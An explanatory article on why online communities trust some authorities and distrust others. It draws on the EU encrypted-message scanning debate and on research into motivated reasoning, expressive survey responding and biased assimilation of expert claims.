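# Selective scepticism: why online communities trust authority on some issues and distrust it on others

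## What does it mean to trust authority selectively?

Selective scepticism means applying a stricter standard to some authorities or claims than to others with equally good support. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have studied it, mostly by asking why individuals accept one expert's word and dismiss another's. Critics also accuse online communities of it, since anyone can compare a community's posts on unrelated subjects. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and experiments in the United States. Few researchers have tracked the same forum members across issues, so conclusions about forums often rest on how other people behaved in a survey or a laboratory.

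Members of a technology forum might answer vaccine critics with links to epidemiologists and defend encrypted messaging with links to cryptographers. When a police chief or an intelligence official says that the state needs access to private messages, the same members might dismiss the statement as worthless. To an outsider, they would seem to pick their authorities to suit their conclusions.

The forum is a composite, but the dispute over messages is real. Since 2022 the European Union has been debating a child sexual abuse regulation that many people call Chat Control. The European Commission's original proposal included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), 594 researchers from 34 countries urge the EU to reject indiscriminate scanning. They argue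 that nobody can yet detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent, so scanning would expose the intimate messages of millions of innocent people.

European police chiefs, by contrast, asked technology companies in a 2024 joint declaration to preserve "lawful access" (the ability to give investigators suspects' data under legal safeguards) and to keep looking for illegal activity on their own platforms. Britain's National Crime Agency explained in *European police chiefs call for end-to-end encryption roll out* that the 32 chiefs feared companies were introducing encryption in a way that would hamper investigations.

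So far the researchers have had some success. The European Parliament moved in July 2026 to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the scanning rules, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). By late November negotiators had provisionally done the same, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). The researchers still found the latest proposal ambiguous about this.

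The kind of reaction described above appears on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where a user named belter posted *Denmark's Justice Minister calls encrypted messaging a false civil liberty*. One commenter asked why the minister needed an exception from the rule. Another looked forward to reading the minister's leaked emails. Both object to the minister's position and to what the minister might do with it, rather than disputing a fact. A few comments cannot show what a whole forum thinks, and these don't mention vaccines.

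### Knowledge and power

"Authority" has two meanings here. An epistemic authority is a person or body whose greater knowledge gives others a reason to believe what they say. A governing authority is a person or body with the power to make and enforce decisions, whether or not they know more than others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws a similar line between theoretical authorities, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, and practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A driver who thinks a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is silly can still have a duty to obey it. The theologian Schubert Ogden described the same contrast from the perspective of the person subject to authority, who believes an authority because of its knowledge and obeys one because of its office. Governing authority, as defined above, requires only the power. Political philosophers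 have argued for centuries over the separate question of whether the holder has a right to that power.

The forum's selective trust looks less odd once expertise is separated from power. Members encounter epidemiologists and cryptographers as people who know something. They encounter police and intelligence officials, at least in part, as people seeking powers that members may not want them to have. The Danish justice minister's remark about encrypted messaging is a clear example. Whether encrypted messaging is a civil liberty is a question about rights, and a justice minister has no special knowledge of that, so a reader can reject the remark without rejecting expertise.

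Many bodies hold both kinds of authority, though, so the distinction only partly excuses the forum. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) gives the example of the head of a fire department, who has executive power because she knows more than others about fires and rescues. Police chiefs are in a similar position because they know how investigations fail. Their complaint that encryption stops companies from seeing offences on their own platforms is a factual claim that follows fairly directly from the cryptographers' own definition of end-to-end encryption. A forum member who dismisses that claim along with the demand for access has extended distrust of the police's power to their knowledge.

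The researchers' letter also mixes technical claims with value judgments. Its signatories have rare expertise on error rates and on how attackers could abuse a scanning system. But when they compare scanning to a camera in every living room, they are arguing about what a free society should tolerate, and their expertise in cryptography adds little to that argument, whether it is good or bad.

Intelligence agencies are harder to place, since they know a great deal and publish little of it. Jäger distinguishes several definitions of epistemic authority. One requires only that a person believes the authority is in a substantially better position to know, so a charlatan with a following would qualify. An objective definition requires that the authority really is in that position. A functional definition also requires that the authority is able and willing to help the other person reach their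 own goals of knowledge or understanding. An agency easily meets the objective definition when the subject is its own surveillance, but it may well fail the functional one, because secrecy prevents it from showing outsiders what it knows. A forum member can therefore regard an agency as very well informed and still have little reason to take its public statements at face value.

### Trust and expert consensus

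According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, to trust someone is to rely on them to be both competent and willing to do something, while accepting the risk that they will let you down. Trust normally takes the form "A trusts B to do X". People trust a surgeon to operate on them, for example, but not to prepare their tax return. Trust is therefore selective almost by definition, so we learn very little just from knowing that a forum trusts some authorities and not others.

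Survey averages can hide selective distrust. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists, but notes that such averages coexist with the rejection of particular findings. A person can trust scientists in general without trusting them about a particular vaccine.

Expert consensus is the view that the great majority of qualified specialists in a field share. It is a stronger reason for belief than the word of a single expert, who may be an outlier, but it is harder for a layperson to see. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), a study of Twitter discussions about COVID-19, points out that health institutions seldom put a number on the consensus behind their advice, and that people may then turn to a credible-looking minority who support a contrarian view. The 594 signatures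 on the scanning letter show that many qualified people hold its position, but not how many of their colleagues declined to sign. The signatories may well speak for most of their field, but one would need a survey of the field to know.

### Three conditions for a double standard

If selective trust is normal, a charge of selective scepticism needs something more. Three conditions must hold together:

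1. The same person accepts one authority and rejects the other.
2. The two claims have comparable support.
3. The person holds the two claims to different standards of proof.

Trusting and distrusting authority is inconsistent only if the same person does both. Two forum members can disagree about the police without either being inconsistent.

Comparable support matters because a careful person should reject a weaker claim, even from a source they usually trust. Jäger discusses a patient whose doctor has always given sensible advice but then recommends taking 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop deferring, and doesn't need a medical degree to see that. Jäger cites the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, who argues that a layperson in such a case may have evidence that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that the claim has implications that another discipline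 shows to be false.

A person applies different standards of proof when they demand more evidence for one claim than for another, for example by asking for raw data from an agency they dislike but accepting a press release from one they like. Reaching different verdicts is not enough to show this, since the same standard can lead someone to accept one claim and reject another.

Judgements of politicians can meet all three conditions. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological research, describes how people switch comparisons. They compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and find the conduct disgraceful, but compare one they like with how other politicians actually behave, and find it not so bad. When the conduct is the same, one person has applied two standards to equivalent cases. People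 can apply this double standard without noticing, because each comparison is reasonable.

A difference in trust between two kinds of scientist is less conclusive. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) asked two groups of non-experts how much they trusted climate scientists and scientists in other fields. Both groups trusted climate scientists less, but they rated both kinds of scientist far above the neutral midpoint of the scale, and these were the largest effects in the study. The same respondents answered both questions, so the same-person condition holds. But the questions concerned scientists in general rather than two claims with known support, and a lower rating does not show what evidence a respondent would demand. The gap might come from a double standard or, equally, from an honest opinion that the climate is harder to study than, say, chemistry.

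The opening forum's apparent double standard is mostly not a real one, at least on the facts given so far. Nobody has checked whether the members who cite epidemiologists are the same ones who reject the police. The claims also differ in kind. "This vaccine prevents severe illness" is a statement that trials can test, while "the police should have access to messages" is a demand that evidence about crime can't settle alone. A member would be applying a double standard if they accepted a factual claim from cryptographers on thin evidence but rejected an equally well-supported factual claim from the police. Such members surely exist, but the thread on the Danish minister does not show how common they are.

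### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

When a person meets all three conditions, the explanation psychologists have studied most is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased towards the conclusion a person wants to reach. The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two goals that people bring to a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and tends to use the beliefs and mental strategies that seem most appropriate to the question. A person with a directional goal wants one particular conclusion and tends to use the beliefs and strategies most likely to produce it.

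Kunda reviewed many experiments on the effect of accuracy goals. In one simulated murder trial, subjects who expected to have to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. This happened only if they were given that expectation before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took the evidence in, not merely how they presented their answer. In another experiment, however, subjects who expected to justify a prediction were more easily swayed by irrelevant information, apparently because they thought harder about all of it.

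Kunda argued that people with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for facts and principles that would support the conclusion they want, without realising that a different wish would have brought different ones to mind. Kunda, following earlier work, called the result an "illusion of objectivity". People might even be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions. This fits the suspicion about the forum rather well. "Listen to the people who study this" and "officials have misled us before" are both respectable principles, and a member could use whichever one supported the conclusion they wanted that day and feel consistent throughout.

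Hutmacher and colleagues regard the basic effect as robust, because researchers have reproduced it with many topics and methods, but they find it unclear what conditions it requires. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome could set it off. Others think the wish has to involve a person's self-image. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the harms of coffee may be protecting a daily pleasure or their idea of themselves as a coffee drinker, and it is difficult to design a study that tells these apart.

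Researchers also disagree about whether to measure attitudes to a specific issue, such as encryption, or the broader worldview beneath them, such as a general suspicion of the state. A broader worldview could explain why one person resists official claims on several unrelated subjects, but measuring it misses exceptions, such as conservatives who strongly favour climate policy. It is also unclear who is most prone to the bias. In some studies people with better reasoning skills showed less of it, while in others they used those skills to defend what they already thought. The bias does seem stronger when the information is ambiguous, as it is in most public claims about secret surveillance, where outsiders can check very little.

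Even when bias is clear, its cause is uncertain, because people often already believe what they want to be true. At least five things could explain a forum like the one above. Different members may be speaking on different issues, so that the group looks inconsistent although each person in it is consistent. Members may want a certain conclusion and count whoever supports it as an expert, a tendency that psychologists call biased assimilation. They may adopt the positions of a group they value in order to keep their place in it. They may have prior beliefs about how reliable epidemiologists and police officials are, and apply them quite evenly. Or their trust may depend on who is in charge, so that the same agency gains and loses credibility as governments change.

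## Is the community inconsistent, or are different people speaking?

When comments on a forum cite epidemiologists one day and dismiss police chiefs the next, the simplest explanation is that different members wrote them. The apparent inconsistency is then a composition effect, and accusing the forum of hypocrisy doesn't identify any member who has been inconsistent.

Internet users jokingly call this mistake the "goomba fallacy". Know Your Meme's *The Goomba Fallacy* traces it to January 2024, when a user of X complained that video game journalists attacked one game as a soulless cash grab but defended a remastered version of an old one. The next day another user posted a cartoon in which a reader merges two people with opposite opinions into one self-contradicting person and decides that everyone on the site is stupid except himself. A third user redrew the figures as Goombas, the mushroom-like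 enemies in the Super Mario games, and that version spread. In one later example, one Goomba wants to abolish the death penalty, another wants to execute child molesters, and the reader imagines a single Goomba who wants both.

The programmer Glyph describes the same mistake in a blog post, *DANGIT*, short for "Diffuse, Amorphous, Nebulous, Generalized Internet Takes". People say that "Twitter thinks" something when they have seen a few posts from one excitable group of users. Glyph blames the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Anyone who argues with this imaginary opponent will find its views wildly inconsistent, but, as Glyph writes, "to be self-contradictory, one needs to have a self". Glyph doubts that a better algorithm would help much, since even a chronological feed mixes posts by people who have never heard of each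 other.

All this shows that it is easy to mistake different people's views for one community's inconsistency, but not how often people do so. One Tumblr user quoted by Know Your Meme guessed that at least 80% of hypocrisy complaints actually describe two different people.

### How many members hold both views?

Suppose that 60% of a forum's members trust health agencies and 60% distrust what the police claim. The share who hold both views could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if everyone who doesn't trust health agencies also distrusts the police, because those members make up 40% of the forum and the other 20% who distrust the police must trust health agencies. If the two opinions are unrelated, 60% of the 60% hold both, which is 36%. The share is 60% if the same people hold both views.

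If a share *a* of a group holds one view and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. If a poll found a 60% majority for each view, the charge of inconsistency could apply to anywhere from 20% to 60% of the members.

The defence that different people are speaking gets weaker as a forum becomes more one-sided. If 90% of members trust health agencies and 90% distrust the police, at least 80% hold both views.

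Readers seldom see a poll, though. They see threads, from which they can learn much less. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members and 5% of them comment on any given thread. Five hundred people comment on a vaccine story and all back the epidemiologists. Five hundred comment on an encryption story and all reject the police. The two threads may have no commenters in common, so possibly no member holds both views. If members chose their threads at random, about 25 people would comment on both.

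A unanimous thread is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If 40% of members disagreed with the majority and commented as readily as everyone else, a thread with 500 commenters would include about 200 dissenters. When none appear, a reader can't tell from the thread whether nearly all members agree, dissenters are staying quiet, or votes and moderators have hidden their comments.

### Few people write most of what readers see

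Commenters are not a random sample of a community's members, and readers are bad at allowing for this. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,090 American adults' guesses about Reddit and Facebook with figures from the platforms. On Reddit, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months, but participants guessed about 41%. On Facebook, 8.5% of users had shared false news, but the average guess was 47%.

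In the first of the three surveys, participants guessed that accounts with toxic comments wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, which was close to the true figure of 33%. But they thought these accounts were a large number of moderately active users, when they were a small number of very active ones. Participants who spent more time on Reddit didn't guess more accurately.

Lee and colleagues tested whether participants overestimated the number of toxic accounts because they had a looser idea of what counts as toxic. They had 185 people sort sample comments into toxic and non-toxic, and the results closely matched those of the software behind the Reddit figures. Only eight of the 185 avoided overestimating the number of accounts. However, the size of both the toxic minority and the error depends on the definition. The 3.1% figure covers accounts that posted comments nine in ten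 people would probably find severely toxic. If five in ten is enough, 33% of accounts qualify and the overestimate shrinks to about 8 percentage points.

Participants who learned the real figures saw less moral decline among their fellow citizens and judged more accurately how many others shared their dislike of harmful posts. But they did not become less cynical or more trusting in general.

These studies measured abuse and false news, not scepticism about officials. A polite comment rejecting a police claim wouldn't count as toxic. The lesson probably still applies, since a reader who sees thirty scornful comments about the police learns very little about how many members agree.

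Heavy posters also make it more likely that the same people are speaking in different threads, which complicates the composition effect. Suppose only the 1,000 most active members of the 10,000-member forum ever comment, and each thread attracts 500 of them at random. On average, 250 people would then appear in both threads, rather than 25. An apparent contradiction between threads is therefore more likely to be real when a small, prolific group writes most of the comments, although the threads are then a worse guide to what silent members think.

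### Who turned up to discuss COVID-19 research

Twitter during the pandemic shows how far public discussion can drift from expert opinion. *Here's Your Evidence* draws on about 25,000 COVID-19 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and 1.24 million tweets mentioning them. To estimate the scientific consensus, two of the study's researchers read the abstracts of 200 random preprints on each of four topics and judged whether each paper supported or opposed official guidance. They left out papers that took no clear side, 14% to 29% of the sample depending on the topic, and treated the split among the rest as the consensus.

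The researchers sorted the 346,000 users using retweets, which usually signal agreement. The retweet network fell into two camps, and a program trained on 200 hand-labelled users assigned everyone else to one of them. It classed 29% of users as "contrarian", meaning opposed to official guidance, and the rest as "conformist". The table compares the papers with the people discussing them.

| Topic | Papers opposing official guidance | Tweets from contrarian users | Contrarian share of users | Tweet share divided by paper share |
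|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% | 10.8 |
| Dangers of COVID-19 | 5.8% | 29.6% | 32.8% | 5.1 |
| Masks, lockdowns and other transmission measures | 6.5% | 21.7% | 23.6% | 3.3 |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 2.2 |

Contrarian users' share of the vaccine conversation was nearly 11 times the share of vaccine research that supported their side. A few popular papers accounted for much of this gap. Half of the 20 most-mentioned vaccine papers opposed official guidance, compared with about one in 24 in the random sample.

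*Misrepresenting Scientific Consensus on COVID-19* (2021), a smaller study of the same platform, looked at Nobel laureates instead of papers. Relative to laureates who kept to the consensus, one dissenting laureate got about 43 times the expected attention in general COVID-19 tweets and 426 times in tweets about vaccines. Before the pandemic, the balance of tweets had been close to what the consensus would predict. Because there was only one dissenter, the exact multiples may reflect that person's fame as much as the public's taste for dissent, but the direction is the same.

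The table may not be a good measure of error. Tweeting about a paper is not the same as endorsing its evidence, and a paper that contradicts official advice is more newsworthy than one that confirms it, so some imbalance would appear even among sensible readers. The method also gives weak and strong preprints the same weight. The researchers caution that misinformed users may post more than others, so the percentages don't describe the opinions of Twitter users in general, let alone the public.

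In the users column, contrarians made up 24% of the people tweeting about masks and lockdowns but 46% of those tweeting about vaccines. Since the researchers gave each user a single label for all topics, the difference can only come from which users tweeted about each topic. Someone who read the mask papers and then the vaccine papers would have seen Twitter become much more hostile to official advice without anyone changing their mind.

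### Do people mean what they tell a survey?

Surveys avoid the problem of different people commenting on different issues, because the same person answers every question. But respondents may answer to show loyalty rather than to report a belief, which political scientists call expressive responding. For example, a Republican might know that unemployment fell under Barack Obama but say that it rose. Most of the research concerns Democrats and Republicans answering factual questions about American politics, not forum members judging experts.

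The usual test is to pay people for correct answers. If partisans know the truth but are withholding it, a small reward should get more of them to give it. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two nationally representative surveys, from 2004 and 2008, with factual questions on matters such as unemployment and the federal debt. Some respondents got $1 or $2 for each correct answer. The researchers measured bias as the share of answers that wrongly made the respondent's party look good minus the share that wrongly made it look bad. Without payment, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias fell to 6.1 points.

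In the 2008 survey, a short message asking people to answer as accurately as they could reduced bias about as much as offering $2 per answer. Without any incentive, politically knowledgeable people showed the most bias, but this pattern disappeared with an incentive.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, got similar results with a different measure, the average distance between Republican and Democratic answers. Entry in a lottery cut this gap from 12% of the scale to 5%. In a second experiment, direct payments of 10 cents to $1 cut it from 15% to 6%, and the $1 payment alone cut it by 80%.

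These results don't show that half or more of partisan disagreement about facts was pretence. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), co-written by one of the same researchers, points out that payment could change people's answers in several ways. It could reduce cheerleading, the literature's term for giving answers one knows to be false. It could also make people think harder when they don't know the answer and would otherwise have guessed in their party's favour. Or someone might sincerely use "my party runs the economy well" as a rule of thumb, and abandon it when money is at stake.

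There is good evidence that people often guess. When Bullock and colleagues offered "don't know" as an option with no reward, people chose it 15% of the time. When they paid for correct answers and paid a smaller amount for "don't know", that rose to 46%. Payment also did not make respondents in the 2008 survey significantly more accurate, which weakens the idea that they knew the truth all along.

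Some experiments isolate cheerleading. Bullock and Lenz describe one in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which had more people in it. Obama's crowd was far larger, but 15% of Trump voters gave the wrong answer, against 2% of Clinton voters. Respondents could answer by looking at the photographs, without guessing or relying on memory. In another experiment, Adam Berinsky let some respondents finish a survey five minutes early if they denied that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% still said that he was, almost the same as the 44% who said so with no inducement. Either they believed it or saving five minutes was too small an incentive to change their answer.

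More recent work mostly finds less pretence than the 2015 experiments suggested. In a 2026 article, Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies containing 242 questions. According to the summary *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, treatments designed to discourage expressive responding shrank the measured partisan gap by about 25% on average. Graham found no sign that the effect was larger among strong partisans or better-educated people, although both leading explanations predict that it should be.

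Graham also paid people for correct predictions about the economy after Donald Trump's 2024 victory, when nobody could look up the answers. PsyPost reported in 2025 that the results gave no evidence of expressive responding. In a panel study of the 2020 election, researchers invented false stories, some damaging to a respondent's own side and some to the other. People who wanted to score points should have claimed to believe more of the stories about their opponents, but respondents generally believed both kinds at similar rates. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a notice from CCPP, the Northwestern University research centre whose director co-wrote the study, concludes that they do.

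Researchers still disagree about whether partisans sincerely believe the answers they give in surveys. *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, which reports four experiments in the United States and Israel, finds insincere answers when people have to tell factual statements from opinions. Respondents were less partisan than ordinary surveys suggest, but no more accurate. A 2022 review, *Expressive Survey Responding*, describes the evidence for insincerity as limited and ambiguous. Insincerity matters, according to the review, because partisans who knowingly give wrong answers in a survey can still act on the right ones elsewhere.

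A survey respondent who says they trust one authority and distrust another probably means it, though some of what they say may be for show. Forum comments may be more for show, because commenters have an audience that can applaud them, while survey respondents answer in private. "Never believe a cop" may be closer to a football chant than to a considered view about police statistics. The payment experiments tested only survey answers, so they don't show how much more of what people say in comments is for show.

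### Following the same people

To show that a forum's members contradict themselves, a researcher would need the comment histories of people who had posted on both subjects, such as vaccines and police access to messages. Two threads would include too few such people, perhaps 25 in the example above and perhaps none. The researcher would have to pool years of threads and check whether both views appear in the same accounts more often than chance would predict.

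A researcher would then have to read the comments closely to separate factual claims from political demands and jokes. A member who trusts epidemiologists and distrusts the police meets only the first of the three conditions for a double standard. The researcher would still need pairs of claims with comparable support and a record of the evidence the member asked for in each case. A private survey of the same members, with payment for correct answers to factual questions, would help separate what they believe from what they say for show.

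Even a study this careful would mostly describe heavy posters, since people who comment once a year seldom leave a record on two subjects.

*Here's Your Evidence* includes a small check of whether individuals are inconsistent. Before training their program, two of the researchers read the tweets of 200 randomly chosen users with at least three interactions in the retweet network to judge each person's stance on COVID-19. They found nobody who followed official guidance on one topic, such as masks, and opposed it on another, such as vaccines, and concluded that such people are exceptionally rare.

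That is evidence of consistency within individuals, but it is limited. If 1.5% of users held mixed views, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Some of the 200 may have tweeted about only one topic and so had no chance to show inconsistency. Most importantly, every topic concerned the same pandemic and much the same official advice. A user who trusted health agencies on vaccines but dismissed the police on encryption would have counted as consistent.

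## Do people judge experts by whether they agree with them?

Many apparent contradictions may come from different people, but some individuals do accept one authority and reject another. They may be judging experts by whether they agree with their conclusions. This is called biased assimilation, and it affects how people rate both evidence and the experts who present it.

Biased assimilation could distort a person's idea of what experts think in four steps:

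1. People look for sources that they expect to agree with them.
2. They accept welcome claims quickly and search unwelcome ones for faults.
3. They judge a source's competence partly by its conclusion, so an expert who disagrees with them seems less of an expert.
4. When they later ask themselves what experts think, they remember mainly the ones they accepted.

People can favour experts who agree with them without being dishonest. A forum member who opposes police access to messages might follow cryptographers and privacy campaigners, find faults in a police chief's figures and decide that the chief doesn't understand encryption. If a friend later asked what informed people think, the member would remember the cryptographers.

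There is good evidence, mostly from American students and survey respondents, on how people choose, examine and rate sources, but much less on what they remember afterwards.

### The death penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the classic test in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They screened 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read two studies, both invented by the researchers, of whether executions deter murder. One found that they do and the other that they don't.

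One study compared murder rates in the same states over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results. The students read a description and criticisms of each study and rated how well it had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people. The table shows the average ratings in both versions.

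| Participants | Study finding that executions deter murder | Study finding that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Replication, supporters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Replication, opponents | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Each side rated the study it agreed with about two to three points higher than the other. This part of the 1979 result has held up very well.

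Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But these figures are the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found this polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence does polarise people, but not often.

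The 1979 design also lacked a comparison group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock corrected this by randomly giving new participants different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Among people without extreme views, each additional study moved beliefs about deterrence towards its finding by roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. People with extreme views also moved towards the evidence, though those estimates are less certain.

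People can rate a study as poor and still learn a little from it, so a scornful forum comment about an expert is good evidence of the commenter's opinion of the expert, but weaker evidence that the expert's argument had no effect.

### Choosing sources and arguing with them

Lord and colleagues chose what their students read, but people outside the laboratory choose for themselves. The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) studied that choice in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, using two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University.

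Participants saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments and could open eight. Labels showed which group had made each argument, such as the National Rifle Association (the main American gun-owners' lobby) or the Democratic Party. The researchers had told participants where each group stood and asked them to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students.

The third of participants who knew the most about politics still chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. People preparing to explain a debate to others have little reason to favour one side this heavily in their reading.

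Participants then rated the strength of eight arguments on the other issue, four from each side. They rated the ones they agreed with as stronger, although the eight arguments scored about equally across the whole sample. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that could be chance. The most knowledgeable participants and those with the strongest views spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25–50%.

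In the second experiment, participants listed their thoughts, which gave some idea of how they had used the extra time. Unwelcome arguments prompted far more thoughts than welcome ones, and almost all of those thoughts were critical. When participants added a fact or argument of their own, it nearly always supported their existing view.

Unlike the replications of the death penalty experiment, these experiments found polarisation when comparing attitudes before and after participants rated the arguments. The most knowledgeable participants became about 27% more extreme on affirmative action. Taber and Lodge, who took their arguments from real campaign groups, think that earlier researchers missed the effect because they used dull arguments and crude measures of attitude.

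Participants who knew little about politics showed little or no bias in their ratings. Taber and Lodge think they lacked the motivation and knowledge to defend an opinion, not that they were fairer. Each comparison group had only about 20 students, so the measured differences between groups are rough. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, regulars on a specialist forum may be more prone to this bias than casual visitors, because they know enough to find fault with most claims.

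### Who counts as an expert?

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked why Americans disagree about facts on which scientists largely agree. Their theory, cultural cognition, holds that people tend to form beliefs about risks that suit their values.

They measured the values of a sample of 1,500 American adults on two scales:

- **Hierarchy and egalitarianism.** People at the hierarchical end accept differences in rank and authority, while people at the egalitarian end want wealth and power shared more equally. Someone who thinks the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights scores as more hierarchical.
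- **Individualism and communitarianism.** People at the individualist end think individuals should look after themselves without interference, while people at the communitarian end think society should secure everyone's welfare. Someone who thinks the government interferes too much in everyday life scores as more individualist.

The main comparison is between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. According to the theory, hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental dangers because admitting them would justify restrictions on business. Egalitarian communitarians, who are more suspicious of business, find the same dangers easy to believe.

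In the survey part of the study, 78% of egalitarian communitarians but only 19% of hierarchical individualists thought most scientists agree that global temperatures are rising. The two groups therefore disagreed about what experts think as well as about the climate.

A survey can't show why the two groups differed, since they might simply have read different newspapers. In the experiment, therefore, Kahan and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a friend wanted to know whether a book's author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The book was about climate change, nuclear waste disposal or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The author always had excellent credentials, including a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government. Only the author's position varied. Each participant read a randomly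 assigned extract that described the risk as either high or low.

When an author said that climate change was a serious risk, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the author as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When an author with the same credentials played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept the author as an expert. Similar divisions appeared over nuclear waste and handguns.

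Both groups misjudged the scientific consensus on some issues, so the climate results don't show that one group accepts science and the other doesn't. Kahan and colleagues compared each group's idea of the consensus with the Academy's reports. Hierarchical individualists disagreed with the Academy on climate change. Egalitarian communitarians disagreed with it on nuclear waste, which the Academy thought could be stored safely deep underground. On concealed handguns, both groups were more confident than the Academy, which found that the evidence couldn't show whether laws allowing people to carry them raised or lowered crime.

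"The problem isn't that one side 'believes' science and another side 'distrusts' it," Kahan said when the research came out (UPI, 2010). Each side seems to have thought it was following the scientists.

A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose two people come across the same 20 experts, of whom 16 (80%) say that something is dangerous and four say that it is safe. One person wants it to be safe, accepts all four reassuring experts and only four of the other 16, and remembers an even split. The other wants the danger confirmed, accepts all 16 who warn of it and only one of the four who don't, and remembers near-unanimity. The experiment measured how people rated an author, but not which experts they remembered months later.

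The experiment also doesn't show why people rated the author as they did. Kahan and colleagues favour an explanation based on loyalty to a group's values, but someone defending a purely personal opinion could give the same answers. So could someone who believed that most scientists disagreed with the author.

*Of preferences and priors*, a set of four studies with 4,010 participants, partly separates the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. Some participants rated a piece of politically relevant research before they knew its result, which gave a benchmark for the ratings of participants who did know it. Those who knew the result rated the research differently depending on their politics, and their preferences and earlier beliefs each independently biased their ratings. Wanting a conclusion to be true therefore seems to affect how people judge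 research, even after allowing for how likely they already thought the conclusion was.

### Agreement against credentials

Everyone in the 2011 experiment judged an author with excellent credentials, so it couldn't test whether agreement matters more than qualifications. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) compared the effects of the two in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*.

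When 208 people were asked which qualities matter in an expert, they didn't rate political preferences as very relevant. Then 498 people read invented biographies of experts on six topics, from skincare to police brutality. The biographies didn't mention the experts' opinions. Long research experience, a relevant degree and recognition from other scientists each raised trust by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect. A degree from a famous university or a large social media following raised it by only about 0.1. So when people didn't know an expert's opinions, they mostly relied on sensible signs of expertise.

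In the last experiment, 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher was either a doctor with a long record of studying the subject or a mechanical engineer with little experience of it, and was pro-choice, pro-life or silent on the question. Participants trusted the doctor more than the engineer, but the researcher's views accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, compared with 7.5% for qualifications.

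Agreeing with participants about abortion raised trust about as much as being a doctor did. An engineer who agreed with the participant scored 5.05 for trust, about the same as a doctor whose views were unknown (4.92). A doctor who disagreed scored 4.01, about the same as an engineer whose views were unknown (3.98). Pro-choice and pro-life participants were equally biased, and people with stronger moral convictions about abortion were more biased.

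Agreement also changed how participants saw the facts of the biography. They thought a researcher who shared their views had studied the subject for longer and had a more relevant degree. A forum member who calls an official unqualified may therefore believe the official is unqualified, even if the complaint began as a disagreement.

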